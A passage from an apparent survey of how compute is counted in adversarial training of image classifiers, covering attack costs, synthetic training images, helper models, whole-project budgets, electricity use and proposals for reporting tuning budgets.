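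This saved up to 96% of the attack steps, depending on the network, and worked better on ImageNet than on smaller images. With a 96% saving, a test that takes as much compute as 39 standard epochs would take less than two epochs' worth. The guarantee applies only to attacks in which the current perturbation fully determines the next, so it does not cover attacks with momentum or a changing step size, such as the PGD versions in AutoAttack.

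A weaker test may be enough during a large study. Bartoldson and colleagues used a 40-step attack for the runs behind their scaling laws, which predict robustness from the size of the network and data set, and AutoAttack for the final models. The 40-step attack takes much less compute than AutoAttack, but the accuracies it gives tend to be about one point higher.

### Synthetic images

Debenedetti and colleagues leave out the compute for generating synthetic images. They argue that it is negligible compared with training, that trained generators are freely available, and that many runs can share the same images. The argument is reasonable for their study because they used one million images that Gowal and colleagues had already released.

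The argument for leaving out the compute used to generate training images is less convincing for larger data sets. Bartoldson and colleagues generated 490 million images, 100 million with each of four generator set-ups and 30 million with each of three others, but their FLOP count covers only the training loop.

The best model used about 300 million generated images. Two of the three generators that made them take 20 steps per image and the other takes 18. Each step needs at least one forward pass through the generator, so making the images took at least 5.8 billion forward passes. Training the classifier on 500 million images at 27 forward units each took 13.5 billion forward units. If a forward pass took as much arithmetic in the generator as in the classifier, making the images would have added 43% to the training compute. If it took a tenth as much, making them would have added about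 4%. Neither figure includes training the generators.

### Starting weights and helper models

Singh and colleagues' 50-epoch, two-step run for their ConvStem networks took 150 passes per image, or 250 counting the standard training that came before it. If all four ConvStem runs in their comparison started from the same weights, dividing those 100 extra passes among them would add 25 to each run, for a total of 175.

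Mendes and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by counting the standard and adversarial phases in the same budget. If 30% of 16 epochs are adversarial, the other 70% are standard and count towards the 16.

Some methods also need a second network during training. Luo and colleagues use a small helper model to estimate whether an image's background helps or misleads the classifier. They list the helper's training time separately from the main run, at 0.041 GPU-hours for CIFAR-10 and 0.538 for ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure is negligible, at about 0.2% of the 17.6 GPU-hours for WideResNet-28-10.

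The method also uses a robust ResNet-18 from RobustBench to locate the object in each picture, but the paper does not list the compute used to train that network. At the paper's measured speed for TRADES, training a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs would take 2.4 GPU-hours, almost 60 times as long as training the helper. Downloading a trained network avoids this work, so the compute counted for a helper depends heavily on who trained it.

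A better tool for locating objects can improve results as much as a new training method does. When Luo and colleagues used SAM, a large general-purpose model for outlining things in pictures, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 54.56% to 56.10%. This 1.54-point gain is slightly larger than their method's 1.46-point gain over its predecessor. They kept the simpler tool as the default because SAM takes much more compute, but they do not say how much more.

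### Whole projects and final runs

A few papers report the scale of the whole project:

| Project | Networks or configurations | Total compute | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mendes and colleagues | 19,208 | About 50,000 GPU-hours | 2.6 GPU-hours |
| Debenedetti and colleagues | 320 | Over 10,000 GPU-hours | Over 31 GPU-hours |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 238 | Over 10²² operations | Over 4 × 10¹⁹ operations |
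| Rice and colleagues | Over 75 | Not stated | Not stated |

Bartoldson and colleagues' project used at least 10²² operations. Their best model, which used the most compute, took about 1.4 × 10²¹ by their own formula, or at most a seventh of the total. The project's 10²² operations would take about 126,000 GPU-hours at 22 trillion operations per second, the average A100 speed in the largest run of Wang, Pang and colleagues. Bartoldson and colleagues also trained preliminary networks to choose learning rates and batch sizes, and do not say whether the 238 runs include these.

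GPU-hours also leave out the electricity for cooling and other equipment. Debenedetti and colleagues allow for it by multiplying the measured energy use by 1.58, the average for data centres in 2018. If their GPUs drew 300 watts on average, 10,000 GPU-hours would use 3,000 kilowatt-hours, or 4,740 with the overhead. At their price of $0.12 per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $570.

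Attributing all this compute to the final model would be misleading. These projects set out to learn how robustness depends on settings, network size and data, and even the networks that performed poorly provided evidence. Bartoldson and colleagues used their results to match the accuracy of the previous best model with 20% fewer operations. That saves about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per run, so about 240 runs of that size would have to benefit to save as much compute as the project used. The saving might justify such a study if many groups can use it.

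### When others can share the cost

Sharing works best for things others can reuse unchanged, such as data, trained weights and records of past runs. Mendes and colleagues published the results of all their configurations, so other researchers can test a new search method on them without training any networks. Debenedetti and colleagues used 70% of their results to fit a model that predicts AutoAttack accuracy from the training recipe, and it predicted the remaining results well. Such a model could rule out poor recipes before anyone trains a network with them, at least for networks and settings similar to the 320 they tested.

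Settings are harder to share because they do not always suit a new data set or training set-up. Luo and colleagues' method beat the three methods they compared it with on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and MNIST, using the same values for its method-specific settings on all four. But the best learning rate that Bartoldson and colleagues found fell from 0.3 to 0.1 as the data set grew from 10 million to 300 million images. Debenedetti and colleagues found some of the best published techniques difficult to reproduce exactly, and suspect that small changes in the training set-up are enough to spoil them. A group that has to retune a method gets only part of the benefit of the original search.

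### Reporting the tuning budget

*Green AI* proposes that researchers report the compute for all their experiments, and Debenedetti and colleagues also cite a proposal by Henderson and colleagues for standard reports of energy use and carbon emissions. Neither proposal is specific to adversarial training. When Debenedetti and colleagues reviewed the main robustness benchmarks in 2023, none accounted for training compute. Rice and colleagues urge researchers to choose checkpoints using held-out images and to examine how accuracy changes during training, which would make comparisons fairer but would not show the compute involved.

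AlgoPerf, a benchmark for ordinary training methods, has two categories with different rules for tuning. In one, every method gets the same limited number of tuning trials. In the other, any tuning counts towards the measured training time. A similar rule for robust classifiers would also have to specify the test attack and state whether the compute used to produce synthetic images and starting weights counts.

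Even without a common rule, a paper could report the best robust accuracy that each method reached after one, two, five and ten trials, along with the compute used up to that point. In the example of the 10-hour and 30-hour methods, the established method would reach its target after 60 GPU-hours and the new one after 100. Readers who expect to reuse the settings many times could then give more weight to the compute needed for each further run.
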